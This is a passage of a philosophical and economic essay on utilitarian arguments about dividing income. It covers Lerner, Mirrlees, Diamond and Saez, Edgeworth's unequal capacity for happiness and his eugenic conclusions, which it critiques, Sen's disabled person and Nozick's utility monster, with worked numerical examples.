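The least realistic assumption is that the stock of resources is fixed. This is roughly true of relief supplies after a flood, but people produce most income by working and investing, and they may do less of both if they can't keep the proceeds.

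People are also not identical, as Sen's example of the disabled person showed. Page points out that the argument doesn't require them to be identical in every way. They can have different tastes in food or music as long as they get the same welfare from the same total income. He is more troubled by the possibility that money gives more pleasure to people who have friends to spend it on, because a strict utilitarian might then favour the popular over the lonely.

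Economists have often rejected comparisons of welfare between people as unscientific. Page replies that a mother makes one whenever she decides which child needs the next ten minutes of her attention, and that refusing to make comparisons in effect endorses the status quo. When he wrote, he thought there was no hard evidence for diminishing marginal utility, but he accepted it partly because people buy insurance that costs more than it pays out on average, which is sensible if a loss twice as large hurts more than twice as much. Survey evidence has since strengthened the case.

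### Lerner's argument from ignorance

The economist Abba Lerner tried to justify equal shares without assuming that people are identical. In *The Economics of Control* (1944), he accepted that people differ in how much satisfaction they get from income but argued that a planner cannot tell who gets more. Any unequal division is then a guess, and because marginal utility diminishes, a wrong guess loses more satisfaction than a right one gains.

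Suppose one of two people gets twice as much welfare as the other from any income, with functions 2 ln x and ln x, and the planner does not know which is which. Equal shares of 100 units give a total of 11.74. If she instead gives 60 to the person she guesses gets more welfare and 40 to the other, the total is 11.88 when she is right and 11.47 when she is wrong. She is equally likely to gain 0.14 or lose 0.26, so equal shares have the higher expected total.

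Meade (1945), in *Mr. Lerner on "The Economics of Control"*, called Lerner's proof elegant. The economist George Stigler, in his own review, complained of "an obsolete hedonism and a dubious probability theory". His complaint about probability has some merit, because not knowing who benefits more is different from knowing that the chances are equal. *Generalized Probabilistic Egalitarianism* (2007) calls the assumption of equal chances Lerner's most controversial.

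Friedman showed how to avoid it by hypothetically sorting everyone into groups according to their unknown capacity to enjoy income. If income has no statistical connection with that capacity, every group has the same average income. People within a group have the same capacity, so the classical argument applies and equal shares maximise the group's total enjoyment. Since the groups have equal averages, everyone ends up with the same income.

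Lerner's conclusion now depends on an empirical claim that could be false. People who enjoy money more may work harder to get it, in which case incomes would already partly reflect capacity. But income also depends on schooling, talent, inheritance and luck, which makes it a poor guide to capacity. Weak evidence justifies only a small departure from equality. In the example above, if the planner has a 60% chance of correctly picking the person who benefits more, she should give the person she picks about 53 units. Even if she is certain, she should give that person only 67.

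Friedman's main objection concerns what happens if planners learn to measure capacity. Suppose they discover a hundred Americans who are such efficient "pleasure machines" that the largest total requires giving each of them ten thousand times anyone else's income. Friedman doubted that Lerner would accept this and concluded that equality was the more fundamental of Lerner's two values. Lerner's reasoning still holds for ignorant planners, but the objection shows that a utilitarian's commitment to equal shares depends on that ignorance. Page would keep a presumption that people are alike, partly because a rule that gives more to sensitive people encourages the rich to claim that they are sensitive.

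### How fast marginal utility falls

Layard, Mayraz and Nickell (2007), in *The Marginal Utility of Income*, estimated how quickly extra income loses its value. They used six large surveys from more than 50 countries, conducted between 1972 and 2005, in which people rated their happiness or their satisfaction with life. They assumed that welfare depends on income y according to

u(y) = (y^(1−ρ) − 1) / (1 − ρ),

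with the logarithm taking the place of this formula when ρ (rho) is 1. Marginal utility is then 1/y^ρ, so a 1% rise in income reduces it by about ρ%. If ρ is 0, a dollar is worth the same to everybody.

Their combined estimate was 1.26, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.16 to 1.37. Estimates from the six surveys ranged from 1.19 to 1.34, and were broadly similar for men and women, younger and older adults, and people with more and less education. At 1.26, a dollar is worth about 18 times as much to someone with $10,000 as to someone with $100,000, compared with 10 times under the logarithm. In the division of 90 and 10, almost 94% of a small transfer could be lost before it stopped being worthwhile.

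These estimates agree more closely than those from studies of choices, which range from 0 to 10 or more when based on people's willingness to take risks. But they depend on treating people's answers as measurements of welfare. If people near the top of a 0–10 scale can't report further gains, the scale itself makes marginal utility appear to fall. Layard and colleagues checked for this using the year-to-year variation in the same people's answers. Correcting for it lowered ρ only to 1.24, although the correction required further assumptions about why answers vary. They also restricted the sample to people aged 30 to 55 and dropped those whose incomes were most out of line with their circumstances, so the estimate provides little evidence about the very rich.

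For *Experienced well-being rises with income* (2021), the happiness researcher Matthew Killingsworth collected more than 1.7 million reports from 33,391 employed Americans during their daily lives. Both momentary feelings and overall life satisfaction rose linearly with the logarithm of income. He found no levelling off above $75,000, contrary to a 2010 study by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton.

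Killingsworth and Kahneman later worked together to resolve the conflict. Fortune's *Money does buy happiness* (2025) reports that they found happiness stopped rising at about $100,000 among the least happy people, kept rising in the middle of the range, and rose faster above $100,000 among the happiest. If this holds, income alone is a poor guide to who would benefit from more money, because the least happy of the well-off would gain very little. The faster rise among the happiest does not show that a dollar is worth more to them as they get richer, because the researchers measured income in proportional steps.

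Killingsworth's self-published *Money and Happiness* (2024) compared 33,269 Americans of varied incomes with two wealthy samples of 49 and 2,129 people. The difference in happiness between the wealthy and middle earners was nearly three times the difference between middle and low earners. *The Happiness of Millionaires*, by Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues, found smaller gains among the wealthy. In its sample of more than four thousand millionaires, those with more than about $8 million to $10 million were modestly happier than those with less, but below that level the richer millionaires were no happier.

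None of this justifies inequality, because the classical argument requires only that marginal utility fall, and it can fall without reaching zero. Killingsworth draws the same conclusion in Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Income Inequality in America Is Hurting Collective Happiness*, where he predicts that the same sum spent on pay rises would produce 100 times as much happiness for people on $40,000 as for people on $4 million. A logarithmic curve gives exactly that ratio, so the prediction extends the curve he found and does not test it independently. It also assumes that the correlation is causal, but happy people may earn more because they are happy, and some of what high earners enjoy may come from interesting work rather than the salary. Layard and colleagues partly addressed this problem by following the same Germans and Britons over several years, and they found a smaller effect of income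 with a similar shape.

### Income relative to other people's

People also seem to care how their income compares with everyone else's. Venkatesh (2025), in *Utilitarianism Is a Form of Egalitarianism*, cites several studies in which people reported higher well-being when they had more than their neighbours or the national average. He adds that health keeps improving as income rises well beyond what people need to pay for food, housing and doctors, and he attributes this to relative position. Some of that pattern could have other causes, since illness reduces earnings and education affects both health and income.

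Whether such comparisons favour equal shares depends on their form. Suppose welfare is the logarithm of one's own income minus half the logarithm of average income. With a fixed stock, the average never changes, so comparisons don't affect which division is best. They matter when redistribution makes society poorer, because a lower average also lowers the standard people measure themselves against. If Ann has 90 and Bob has 10, a small transfer from Ann to Bob now raises total welfare even if nearly 99% of it disappears. If the comparison counted for 0.56 instead of a half, the planner could raise total welfare by burning some of Ann's money. Stark, Jakubek and Falniowski (2014), in *Reconciling the Rawlsian and the utilitarian approaches*, prove a related result for leaky transfers. Once people dislike low relative income strongly enough, a utilitarian chooses the same distribution as someone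 who follows maximin.

Researchers are uncertain how much comparisons with other people affect satisfaction. In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin observed that richer people are more satisfied than poorer people in the same country, but that average satisfaction did not seem to rise as countries grew richer. If he was right, comparison accounts for most of the effect of income. Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers found that satisfaction does rise with national income over time, and Easterlin replied that the relationship disappears over longer periods. People may also change what they mean by "satisfied". *Economic inequality and the long-term future* (Schmidt and Juijn, 2021) mentions Deaton's finding that a larger share of Kenyans than Americans are satisfied with their health, although Americans live much longer.

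Comparisons of more and less equal countries also give mixed results. Schmidt and Juijn describe several studies of developed countries in which people in more unequal places were less satisfied, even after accounting for household income. One study traced the effect among poorer respondents to distrust and a sense of unfairness. In some poorer Eastern European countries, however, greater inequality went with higher satisfaction, perhaps because people saw others getting rich as a sign that their own lives would improve. A utilitarian in a rich country therefore has some reason to think inequality does harm beyond the unequal incomes themselves, but she can't assume this is true everywhere.

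### Mirrlees and the problem of hidden ability

Lerner knew that the stock was not fixed and said that equality would have to compromise with incentives. The economist James Mirrlees worked out this compromise in *An Exploration in the Theory of Optimum Income Taxation* (1971). In his model, people differ in how much they can produce in an hour. The government can see what people earn but not their ability or how hard they work. It chooses a schedule of taxes and payments to maximise total welfare, knowing that people will then decide how much to work.

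A small example shows why it matters what the government can observe. Ann could produce 20 units in a full day's work, and Bob could produce 12. Each person's welfare is the logarithm of their consumption plus the logarithm of the fraction of the day they have free.

| | Ann works | Ann consumes | Bob works | Bob consumes | Ann's welfare | Bob's welfare | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
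| No taxes | 50% | 10 | 50% | 6 | 1.61 | 1.10 | 2.71 |
| Planner sees ability | 60% | 8 | 33% | 8 | 1.16 | 1.67 | 2.84 |
| Planner sees only earnings | 52% | 9.5 | 42% | 6.0 | 1.51 | 1.25 | 2.76 |

A planner who can see ability and wants to maximise total welfare gives Ann and Bob the same consumption, because they get the same welfare from it. She makes Ann work longer, because an hour of Ann's work produces more. Ann, the abler of the two, therefore ends up worse off than Bob, with the same consumption and less free time. This result can reverse only if free time strongly reduces the value of extra consumption. Ann would then get more out of extra consumption than Bob, because she has less free time, and the planner would give her more of it.

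The plan fails if the planner can see only earnings, because Ann can pretend to be Bob. Bob is supposed to earn 4 units and consume 8. Ann can earn 4 units in a fifth of the day and also consume 8, which gives her a welfare of 1.86. Any workable scheme has to leave her at least as well off as she would be if she did this. Since she can always match Bob's earnings with less effort, she can never end up worse off than he does. Because the planner cannot see who is more able, the best scheme takes only about one unit from Ann instead of four.

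Mirrlees's own calculations, with many people and a range of abilities, produced fairly low tax rates combined with payments to the poorest. He admitted that he had expected utilitarian analysis to support high taxes and that it had not. Part of the reason was that the spread of ability he assumed gave his model fewer very high earners than real economies have.

### The best tax rate on the highest incomes

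Peter Diamond, whose coin toss challenged Harsanyi, returned to the question with Emmanuel Saez in *The Case for a Progressive Tax* (2011). They asked what rate a government should charge on income above some high threshold. Their formula is

τ = (1 − g) / (1 − g + a × e).

Here τ (tau) is the tax rate on each further dollar earned above the threshold, including all taxes on earnings. The social value of an extra dollar for a top earner, relative to a dollar of public revenue, is g. With logarithmic utility, if the revenue would benefit someone on $40,000, g for a person on $1.2 million is about 0.03. The parameter a describes how incomes thin out at the top. It equals z / (z − z*), where z* is the threshold and z is the average income of everyone above it. If the threshold is $400,000 and the average above it is $1.2 million, a is 1.2 / 0.8 = 1.5. The elasticity of top incomes, e, is the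 percentage by which they rise when the share of each further dollar that earners keep rises by 1%.

The formula balances two effects of a small increase in the rate. The government collects more on all income above the threshold, but top earners report less income because they work less or find ways to avoid the tax. At the best rate, the welfare gained from the last bit of extra revenue equals the welfare that top earners lose.

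Diamond and Saez set g at zero, on the grounds that an extra dollar means almost nothing to people at the very top. With a at 1.5 and e at 0.25, the best rate is

1 / (1 + 1.5 × 0.25) = 1 / 1.375 ≈ 73%.

Because g is zero, this is also the rate that raises the most revenue. Using 0.03 for g lowers it only to 72%. The elasticity makes far more difference, since the rate is 62.5% if e is 0.4 and about 43% if e is 0.9.

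The formula includes how a top earner's response changes tax revenue but omits its other effects on the rest of society. The best rate is lower if high taxes deter an inventor whose products benefit millions, and higher if they deter an executive from bargaining for pay that would otherwise go to colleagues or shareholders. Estimates of e also tend to cover responses within a few years of a tax change, whereas people choose careers over decades. The 73% figure is best treated as the result of assuming a moderate short-run response.

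Friedman suggested changing what people bring to the market instead of taxing what they earn there. Training for the poor and inheritance taxes might interfere less with production than income taxes. Training could also increase the total stock of resources, so it need not cause any overall loss.

### Long-run effects

Even a small reduction in growth could eventually outweigh the gains from redistribution, as the economist Tyler Cowen has argued. Suppose, as Schmidt and Juijn do for the sake of argument, that each doubling of national income adds 0.1 to average satisfaction on a ten-point scale. An economy that grows at 4% a year instead of 3% will double about seven more times over 500 years, which adds about 0.7 to average satisfaction. If equal shares reduced growth by a percentage point, the long-run loss of satisfaction would be large.

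It is unclear whether more equal shares slow economic growth. Inequality may encourage effort and saving, and the saving could matter most in industrialising economies. But it may also keep poor families from paying for education and let the rich bend public institutions to their advantage. Schmidt and Juijn report that studies from 1994 to 2014 found positive and negative effects of inequality on growth about equally often. They put most weight on a 2014 study by Federico Cingano for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. He measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same income to 100 when one person has all of it. A one-point reduction was associated with about 0.15 percentage points more growth a year.

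Cingano attributed the slower growth to the gap between the bottom 40% of households and everyone else, and found no sign that the very rich getting richer had the same effect. His results support raising low incomes more than they support a 73% top tax rate for its own sake. One favourable study among many conflicting ones is enough to reject the idea that equality must slow growth, but too weak to make growth a strong argument for equality in rich countries.

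Schmidt and Juijn then consider existential risk, the risk that intelligent life from Earth dies out early or permanently loses most of its potential. If future people count as much as present ones, even a small change in this risk could matter more than all the effects within a lifetime. They suggest several ways inequality could increase the risk. Wealthy elites may capture public institutions and leave them too little money for shared protection against disasters. People may trust each other less and cooperate less readily. Political polarisation may grow and make conflict more likely, which could lead to nuclear war or the reckless release of engineered viruses or artificial intelligence.

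The evidence for these links varies in quality. More equal countries have had fewer deaths in natural disasters, after allowing for national income, which is some evidence that equality improves resilience. The correlation of up to 0.95 between inequality and polarisation in the US House of Representatives is weaker evidence than it sounds, because any two things that rise over the same decades will be strongly correlated. Equality could also increase existential risk. Wealthy donors pay for much of the research on such risk, although Schmidt and Juijn answer that countries could reduce income inequality a good deal without eliminating these donors. If equality increases growth, it could also speed up the development of dangerous technology.

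They call this part of their argument speculative and claim only that reducing inequality is more likely to lower existential risk than to raise it. That conclusion is reasonable, but every step in the argument from income to extinction could be wrong, so it should carry little weight against a clear and measurable loss. They also consider small changes in countries as they are now and do not try to find the best level of inequality.

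### How much inequality is left

For things that people do not produce in response to rewards, such as emergency supplies or revenue from a newly discovered oil field, the largest total well-being requires nearly equal shares, with exceptions for people who have special needs. The same is true of inherited wealth, except to the extent that parents work and save to leave it.

Earnings are different, because the stock depends on what people expect to keep. Suppose someone still earns $1.2 million when she pays 30% on the first $400,000 and 73% on the rest. She keeps $496,000, about eleven times as much as a household that lives on $45,000. With an elasticity of 0.9 and a top rate of about 43%, she would keep about $740,000, or sixteen times as much. A utilitarian can therefore defend large differences in income if smaller ones would shrink the stock too much, but not on the grounds that the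 rich earned or deserve the money.

Her case for transfers is strongest when they cross borders. On Venkatesh's figures, $500 would roughly double the annual income of a factory worker in Bangladesh. If utility is logarithmic in income, a dollar is worth 120 times as much to that worker as to someone in a rich country who lives on $60,000, so a small transfer between them would raise total utility even if 99% of it were lost.

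## Unequal capacity for happiness: Edgeworth's case against equal shares

The classical argument for equal shares assumes that everyone gets the same welfare from the same income. Edgeworth dropped this assumption in *The Hedonical Calculus* (1879). He still aimed at the largest total of pleasure and accepted diminishing marginal utility. But he argued that if people differ in their capacity for happiness, the largest total requires giving more to those with a greater capacity.

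### Handing out a fixed stock

On Edgeworth's definition, one person has a greater capacity for happiness than another if she gets more pleasure both from any given amount of "means", chiefly wealth for consumption, and from any given addition to that amount. He admitted that a person can meet one condition without meeting the other. Some people might enjoy affection and virtue so much that they are happier on a bare minimum than lovers of sensual pleasure could be at any income, while the sensual gain more from each further pound. In that case the extra money should go to the sensual, although they are less happy, because the division of a fixed stock depends on how much pleasure each addition produces.

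To find the best division, Edgeworth imagined handing out the stock in small increments. Everyone starts with just enough to reach the zero point of happiness. The first increment goes to someone in the group with the highest capacity, who gains most from it. The next goes to another member of that group, because the first person would now gain slightly less from a further increment. Gains within the group keep falling until an increment would do more good in the group with the next-highest capacity, which then begins to receive increments too, and so on down the scale. People of equal capacity end up with equal means, and people of greater capacity with more.

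A formula makes the steps easier to follow. Yee (2024), in *Edgeworth's mathematization of social well-being*, describes one that Edgeworth discussed in a book of 1877. It came from Gustav Fechner, a psychologist who studied how the strength of a sensation depends on the strength of its stimulus. Applied to income, it gives a person's pleasure as

k × (ln y − ln β),

where y is her income, β (beta) is the threshold at which pleasure begins, and k is her capacity. Edgeworth preferred a more general version in which any curve that keeps rising but flattens could replace the logarithm.

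Suppose Ann has a capacity of 3 and Bob a capacity of 1, each needs 10 units of income to reach the threshold, and the stock is 100 units. Once both have reached the threshold, 80 units remain. Ann's marginal utility is then 3/10 and Bob's is 1/10, so the next 20 units all go to Ann. At 30 units, her marginal utility has fallen to 3/30, the same as Bob's. The remaining 60 units are split three to one, with 45 going to Ann and 15 to Bob. Ann ends up with 75 units and Bob with 25. Their total happiness is 6.96, compared with 6.44 if they had 50 each.

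Bob gets no compensation for a higher threshold. If he needed 20 units instead of 10 to feel any pleasure, he would be less happy at every income, but an extra unit would add as much happiness as before, so his best share would still be 25.

### Why the curve decides how unequal the shares are

Ann's capacity is three times Bob's in each row of this table. Only the shape of the curve differs.

| Welfare from income y | Ann's and Bob's best shares | Their welfare with those shares | Their welfare with 50 each |
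|---|---|---|---|
| k × (ln y − ln 10) | 75 and 25 | 6.04 and 0.92 | 4.83 and 1.61 |
| k × √y | 90 and 10 | 28.46 and 3.16 | 21.21 and 7.07 |
| k × y | 100 and 0 | 300 and 0 | 150 and 50 |

When both have the same income, a further unit does Ann three times as much good as it does Bob. The planner should keep favouring her until her higher income has cancelled this advantage. Under the logarithm, marginal utility is proportional to 1/y, so the advantage disappears once she has three times his income. Under the square root, marginal utility is proportional to 1/√y, so she needs nine times his income. If welfare rises in a straight line with income, a further unit always does her three times as much good, so the planner should give her everything.

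More generally, if marginal utility is k/y^ρ, as in the formula that Layard, Mayraz and Nickell fitted to surveys, then

Ann's share / Bob's share = (Ann's capacity / Bob's capacity)^(1/ρ).

Their estimate of 1.26 for ρ gives Ann about 71 units and Bob 29. If her capacity were only 10% greater than his, she would get about 8% more income. Maximizing total happiness would require giving one person a hundred times another's income only if the first had about 330 times the capacity. Edgeworth's argument therefore justifies great fortunes only if people's capacities differ enormously or if marginal utility falls much more slowly than those surveys suggest.

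In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), Edgeworth compared the planner's problem to dividing fuel among engines of different efficiency. He used the comparison to show that mathematics can be useful without numerical data, as long as we know which quantities are greater and whether they rise or fall. This is true, but such reasoning shows only that Ann should get more than Bob, not whether she should get 51 units or 99.

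### Work, famine and the lowest class

Edgeworth divided labour in the same way as income. He thought that people with the greatest capacity for work, meaning those who tire least from a given amount of it, should do so much more work that they end up more tired than the others. Suppose fatigue rises with the square of the hours worked, and any given number of hours tires Bob three times as much as Ann. The least tiring way to get 40 hours of work from them is to assign Ann 30 hours and Bob 10, which leaves Ann three times as tired as Bob. Edgeworth also assumed that capacity for work and capacity for pleasure generally go together, so his most favoured class would receive the most income and work the hardest.

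Edgeworth argued that if having nothing at all is infinitely painful, shares tend towards equality as the stock shrinks in a famine, even between people of unequal capacity. Whether this is right depends on whether he meant a smaller gap between shares or a ratio closer to one. In Fechner's formula, having nothing is infinitely painful, yet Ann's share is three times Bob's however small the stock becomes, because the formula makes her misery below the threshold three times as intense as his. The gap between their shares does narrow, from 50 units to 5 when the stock falls from 100 units to 10.

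Hunger may well hurt people equally, whether their tastes are refined or simple. Suppose a person's welfare is k × ln y minus 100/y, where 100/y is the pain of privation and is the same for everyone with income y. Total welfare is then highest when Ann gets about 70% of a stock of 1,000 units, 58% of a stock of 100 and 51% of a stock of 10. Edgeworth's conclusion about famine therefore holds in the stronger sense if everyone suffers equally from severe want.

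Edgeworth's account of the lowest class is more disturbing. He let the size of the population vary and asked when an extra person with a low capacity for happiness would still add to the total. If nature supplies a fixed amount of goods, that person uses up goods that others could have enjoyed, so she must be happy enough to make up for their loss. Even the lowest class then has happiness above zero. But people also produce goods. Someone who consumes 10 units and produces 15 leaves five more for everyone else, and their gain can exceed her misery. On Edgeworth's mathematics, the happiness of the borderline class falls below zero if each member produces more than she consumes, so the miserable would be supporting the rest.

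Edgeworth thought there was a lower limit somewhere above starvation, because starving people do no work and because no pleasure of the most favoured could outweigh such privation. He added that no society could in practice hold its lowest class below zero happiness, partly because discomfort leads to political instability. Baccini (2025), in *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism*, regards this as a political constraint from outside the theory. But unrest makes people unhappy, so utilitarians have their own reason to avoid it. The theory would still allow a class to be miserable if it worked hard and caused no unrest.

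### From capacity to "aristocratical privilege"

The derivation so far does not establish who has the greater capacity. To answer this, Edgeworth drew on the evolutionary ideas of his time. He claimed that capacity for pleasure rises with evolution, and he ranked species, peoples and classes on a single evolutionary scale. He wrote that the traditional sentiment in favour of "aristocratical privilege" has a utilitarian ground in "supposed differences of capacity". By "aristocratical privilege" he meant the privileges of humans over animals, of "civilised" over "savage" peoples, and of birth, talent and the male sex.

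Edgeworth therefore thought it not unreasonable that people of rank, once distinguished by courtesy and courage, had received the means to enjoy life and pass those qualities on. He thought skilled people might deserve higher pay, even for more agreeable work, if they also had a greater capacity for pleasure. He supposed that men had a greater capacity for the pleasures of action and contemplation, while women had a finer sense of beauty, which entitled them to certain luxuries, and were weaker, which excused them from the hardest work. He noted that he was relying on existing opinions about women, "whether true or false". He also preferred plural voting to equal suffrage, with extra votes for capacity for happiness as well as for wisdom.

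Edgeworth's proposals for future generations went further. He wanted the most advanced people to receive the most education because he expected them to benefit most from it. He also assumed that replacing any group of parents with an equal number of more capable ones would benefit all later generations. He concluded that people above a certain level of capacity should have as many children as possible and people below it none. He warned against sacrificing the present to the future without the highest scientific certainty, and suggested celibate monasteries and emigration as consolations for those excluded from parenthood.

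Little of this follows from his mathematics. In the division of a fixed stock, capacity is only a number attached to each person. If labourers had the higher numbers, the same derivation would require transferring the landlords' estates to them. Heredity matters only when Edgeworth turns to education and reproduction. The refined tastes he admired do not establish a claim to more income either. By his own account, people with the higher pleasures may need very little money to enjoy them, and a planner should then give more to people whose expensive tastes money does satisfy.

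Historians disagree about when the hierarchy entered Edgeworth's theory. In his first book, *New and Old Methods of Ethics* (1877), he wrote that no sound utilitarian had ever meant "Mr. Pongo", a gorilla then famous in London, to count for one. But he saw no reason for unequal shares between classes as close in evolution as what he called the modern Aryan races. He thought only wide evolutionary gaps, such as the one between humans and apes, justified privilege, and he predicted that "a happy middle class" would inherit the earth. The economist Peter Newman concluded that Edgeworth began with a fairly benign theory of individual differences and only later turned it into eugenics. Baccini answers that the idea of variable capacity had poisoned the theory from the start.

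Baccini has the better case on the dates. Yee quotes passages from the 1877 book that approve of privileges for aristocracies that really are more evolved and suggest a possible justification for laws against Chinese labour. But the idea that people get different amounts of welfare from the same income is not objectionable in itself. It is needed to describe illness and disability, and Amartya Sen later used it to attack utilitarianism on behalf of disabled people.

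Baccini also describes the capacities as weights that give people's pleasures unequal consideration. In Edgeworth's formula, however, k determines how much pleasure someone gets from her income, and the planner adds up the pleasures without weighting them. Edgeworth stipulated that any individual who experiences a unit of pleasure for a unit of time is to "count for one". Ann receives 75 units of income because she gets more pleasure from income than Bob does, but a unit of her pleasure matters no more than a unit of his. Edgeworth still weighted everyone's pleasure equally when he abandoned equal resources, although his remark about the gorilla obscures the difference.

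### Education and the missing measure

William Thompson, an earlier utilitarian and socialist, had attributed differences in capacity for happiness to education and concluded that shares should be equal. Edgeworth replied that hardly anyone could still believe this, given what was known about heredity. That reply is weak, because he offered no evidence that capacity for happiness in particular runs in families, let alone in aristocratic ones.

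His other reply is better. Even if education creates all the differences in capacity, equal shares follow only if further education brings diminishing returns. Suppose there is enough schooling to give Ann and Bob a capacity of 2 each, or to give one of them 3 and the other 1. With equal capacities, they should split the 100 units of income equally, which gives a total happiness of 6.44 under Fechner's formula. With unequal capacities, they should get 75 and 25, which gives 6.96. A planner who controls both schooling and income therefore produces more happiness by favouring one person, because the extra income goes to the one whom schooling has taught to enjoy it. Thompson's argument for equal shares works only if the returns to schooling diminish fast enough to outweigh this effect.

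Still, his objection removes any claim based on birth. If schooling makes the difference, the planner could just as well have favoured Bob, and choosing by coin toss would be as good as choosing by ancestry.

Edgeworth also lacked a way to measure capacity for happiness. His unit was the smallest increment of pleasure a person can notice. He conceded that such "atoms of pleasure" are hard to tell apart, but thought we could see more happiness in one place and less in another. He expected better examinations and a future science of "hedonimetry" to improve such judgments. Meanwhile, he thought we could roughly identify the people with the greatest capacity as those most apt to enjoy the higher pleasures.

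This test favours the educated people who decide which pleasures are higher. It also measures how happy a person can be, but a planner needs to know how much happier extra income would make that person. Edgeworth had raised a similar doubt in the 1877 book. Yee quotes him asking how we know the gorilla doesn't take a superhuman pleasure in simple sensations and muscular movement, or that birds don't enjoy bright colours more intensely than we can imagine. He could only hope psychology would one day provide an answer.

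A modern paper, *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market*, defends Edgeworth's way of weighting people's preferences, which it compares to "one person one vote" with an adjustment for need. It proves that this method follows from a very weak condition on how society's preferences respond to an individual's. Such a theorem can give a planner a reason to adopt a particular unit, but she would still have to find out how many units Ann and Bob each get from a given income.

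Until there was a science of measuring pleasure, which he called hedonimetry, Edgeworth wanted people to be very cautious about applying the principle that every man and woman counts for one. But while nobody can tell who has the greater capacity for happiness, caution should favour equal shares because, as Abba Lerner argued, giving a larger share to the wrong person loses more happiness than giving it to the right person gains.

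### Sen's disabled person

Measuring capacity accurately would not make Edgeworth's conclusion more attractive. In Sen's example, a disabled person gets half as much welfare from any income as a "pleasure-wizard" does. The distribution that maximizes total welfare also gives her less income, so she is, in Sen's phrase, "doubly worse off".

The size of the double loss depends on the formula for ranking societies. Suppose there are 100 units to divide, and that y units give the wizard a welfare of √y and the disabled person half as much.

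| Rule | Wizard's income | Disabled person's income | Wizard's welfare | Disabled person's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 80 | 20 | 8.94 | 2.24 |
| Sum of square roots of welfare | 61 | 39 | 7.83 | 3.11 |
| Nash welfare | 50 | 50 | 7.07 | 3.54 |
| Maximin | 20 | 80 | 4.47 | 4.47 |

Maximizing Nash welfare gives equal shares here because halving one person's welfare at every income halves the product of welfares for every division, so the best division stays the same. The square-root rule gives extra weight to the worse off, but the disabled person still gets less than half the income.

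Utilitarians can reply that disability often makes money more useful. If the disabled person must spend 30 units on a wheelchair and care before she can enjoy income as the other person does, total happiness is greatest when she gets 65 units and the other person gets 35, which leaves each with 35 to enjoy. Sen accepts this, but his example concerns people who are worse off at a given income and also gain less from a further unit when income is divided equally. He claims only that such people could exist. Someone with severe depression that money does little to relieve might be one of them.

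Another reply is that the disabled person's income is more important and should therefore count as producing more utility. Sen rejects this because it changes "utility" from a description of how much better someone's life goes into a judgement about how important it is to help her.

In 1973 Sen proposed the Weak Equity Axiom to exclude the utilitarian result. Under a version he published the following year, if one person is worse off than another whenever they have the same income, the best division of a fixed stock must not give the first person the smaller share. This rules out the first two rows of the table, including the prioritarian one, and allows the other two.

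The axiom is demanding. In an extreme case, a disability might reduce the welfare someone gets from income to a hundredth of the usual amount, and the axiom would still require giving her at least 50 units. These would raise her welfare by 0.07, while the same 50 units would raise the other person's from 7.07 to 10. The axiom applies regardless of the size of these gains. *Beyond Pareto Optimality* argues that it violates, at least in spirit, propositions that rest mainly on two widely accepted principles: impartiality, and the rule that a change is good if it benefits someone and harms nobody.

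By 1979 Sen agreed that the axiom was stronger than he needed, and called the philosopher James Griffin's criticism of it "telling". One can reject utilitarianism by holding only that being worse off gives a person some claim to income, which we must weigh against the claims of those who would gain more. The square-root rule gives weight to both kinds of claim, even though it breaks the axiom.

### Nozick's utility monster

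In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an extreme case of unequal capacity, a "utility monster" that gains far more utility from any sacrifice than other people lose by making it. Utilitarianism seems to require everyone else to give up everything for the monster.

Parfit, in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, replied that the monster's life would have to be millions of times as much worth living as other people's. We cannot imagine such a life even dimly, and he thought we cannot test a moral principle by applying it to a case we cannot imagine.

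If returns diminish as they do for human beings, even a capacity in the millions would not entitle the monster to half the world's income. Suppose it shares that income with eight billion people who each have a capacity of 1. If welfare rises with the logarithm of income, the monster would need a capacity of eight billion to be entitled to half, and with ρ at 1.26 it would need about three trillion. But if welfare rose in a straight line with income for everyone, a monster with a capacity of 1.01 would be entitled to all the income.

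Parfit's reply only partly answers the objection. We can easily picture what the victims lose but not what the monster gains, so our horror at the exchange is poor evidence that the total is the wrong thing to maximise. Yet the principle still implies that the monster should get everything, whether or not we can imagine its life. The reply also doesn't help with Sen's disabled person, whose capacity is half that of the other person, because we can easily imagine that case.

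*Against the Repugnant Conclusion* (2023), a Crooked Timber blog post, dismisses the utility monster on more practical grounds. It argues that utilitarianism as a political philosophy does not work this way, since small improvements for a hundred people outweigh a trillionaire's loss. That is a good answer if everyone affected is human, because a trillionaire gains almost nothing from more wealth. It would not cover digital minds with very large capacities for happiness, if anyone built them.

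Maximin has its own version of the utility monster, a miserable being who would get almost everything despite barely benefiting from it. If a disability reduces one person's welfare to a hundredth, maximin would give that person 99.99 of the 100 units and leave both people with a welfare of about 0.1. When capacity simply multiplies the welfare each person gets from income, Nash welfare avoids both kinds of monster by giving everyone an equal share. But this means that capacity has no effect on the shares, even when a few more units would help one person greatly and hurt the other very little.

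## Equal welfare: whether distribution matters when the total is fixed

Suppose Ann's welfare is 80 and Bob's is 20, and some change would lower hers to 70 and raise his to 30. The total is 100 either way, so a utilitarian is indifferent. A welfare egalitarian thinks the change is an improvement. This disagreement would remain even if both sides knew all the facts, whereas disputes about incentives, or about who gets more out of money, might end.

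The egalitarian is relying on the Pigou-Dalton principle, named after the economists Arthur Pigou and Hugh Dalton, who had incomes in mind. Stated for welfare, it is that moving some welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement, provided that the total stays the same, nobody else is affected and the recipient does not overtake the giver. In symbols, if w₁ is greater than w₂, then

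(w₁ − d, w₂ + d) is better than (w₁, w₂)

for any positive d up to half the gap between them. The sum breaks this principle because it ranks the two outcomes equally. The square-root rule and Nash welfare obey it. When Ann and Bob move to 70 and 30, the sum of the square roots rises from 13.42 to 13.84 and the product from 1,600 to 2,100. Maximin also approves, but only because Bob is the worst-off person. If Carol were at 10, the minimum would be 10 before and after, and maximin would be indifferent.

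Sidgwick would have favoured the change too, since he broke ties in favour of equality. But he would no longer have favoured it if Ann lost 11 units so that Bob could gain 10. Under the square-root rule, the change would still be an improvement if Ann lost up to 17 units, and under Nash welfare, nearly 27. So the practical disagreement is about whether a better distribution is ever worth a smaller total.

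### One life and many lives

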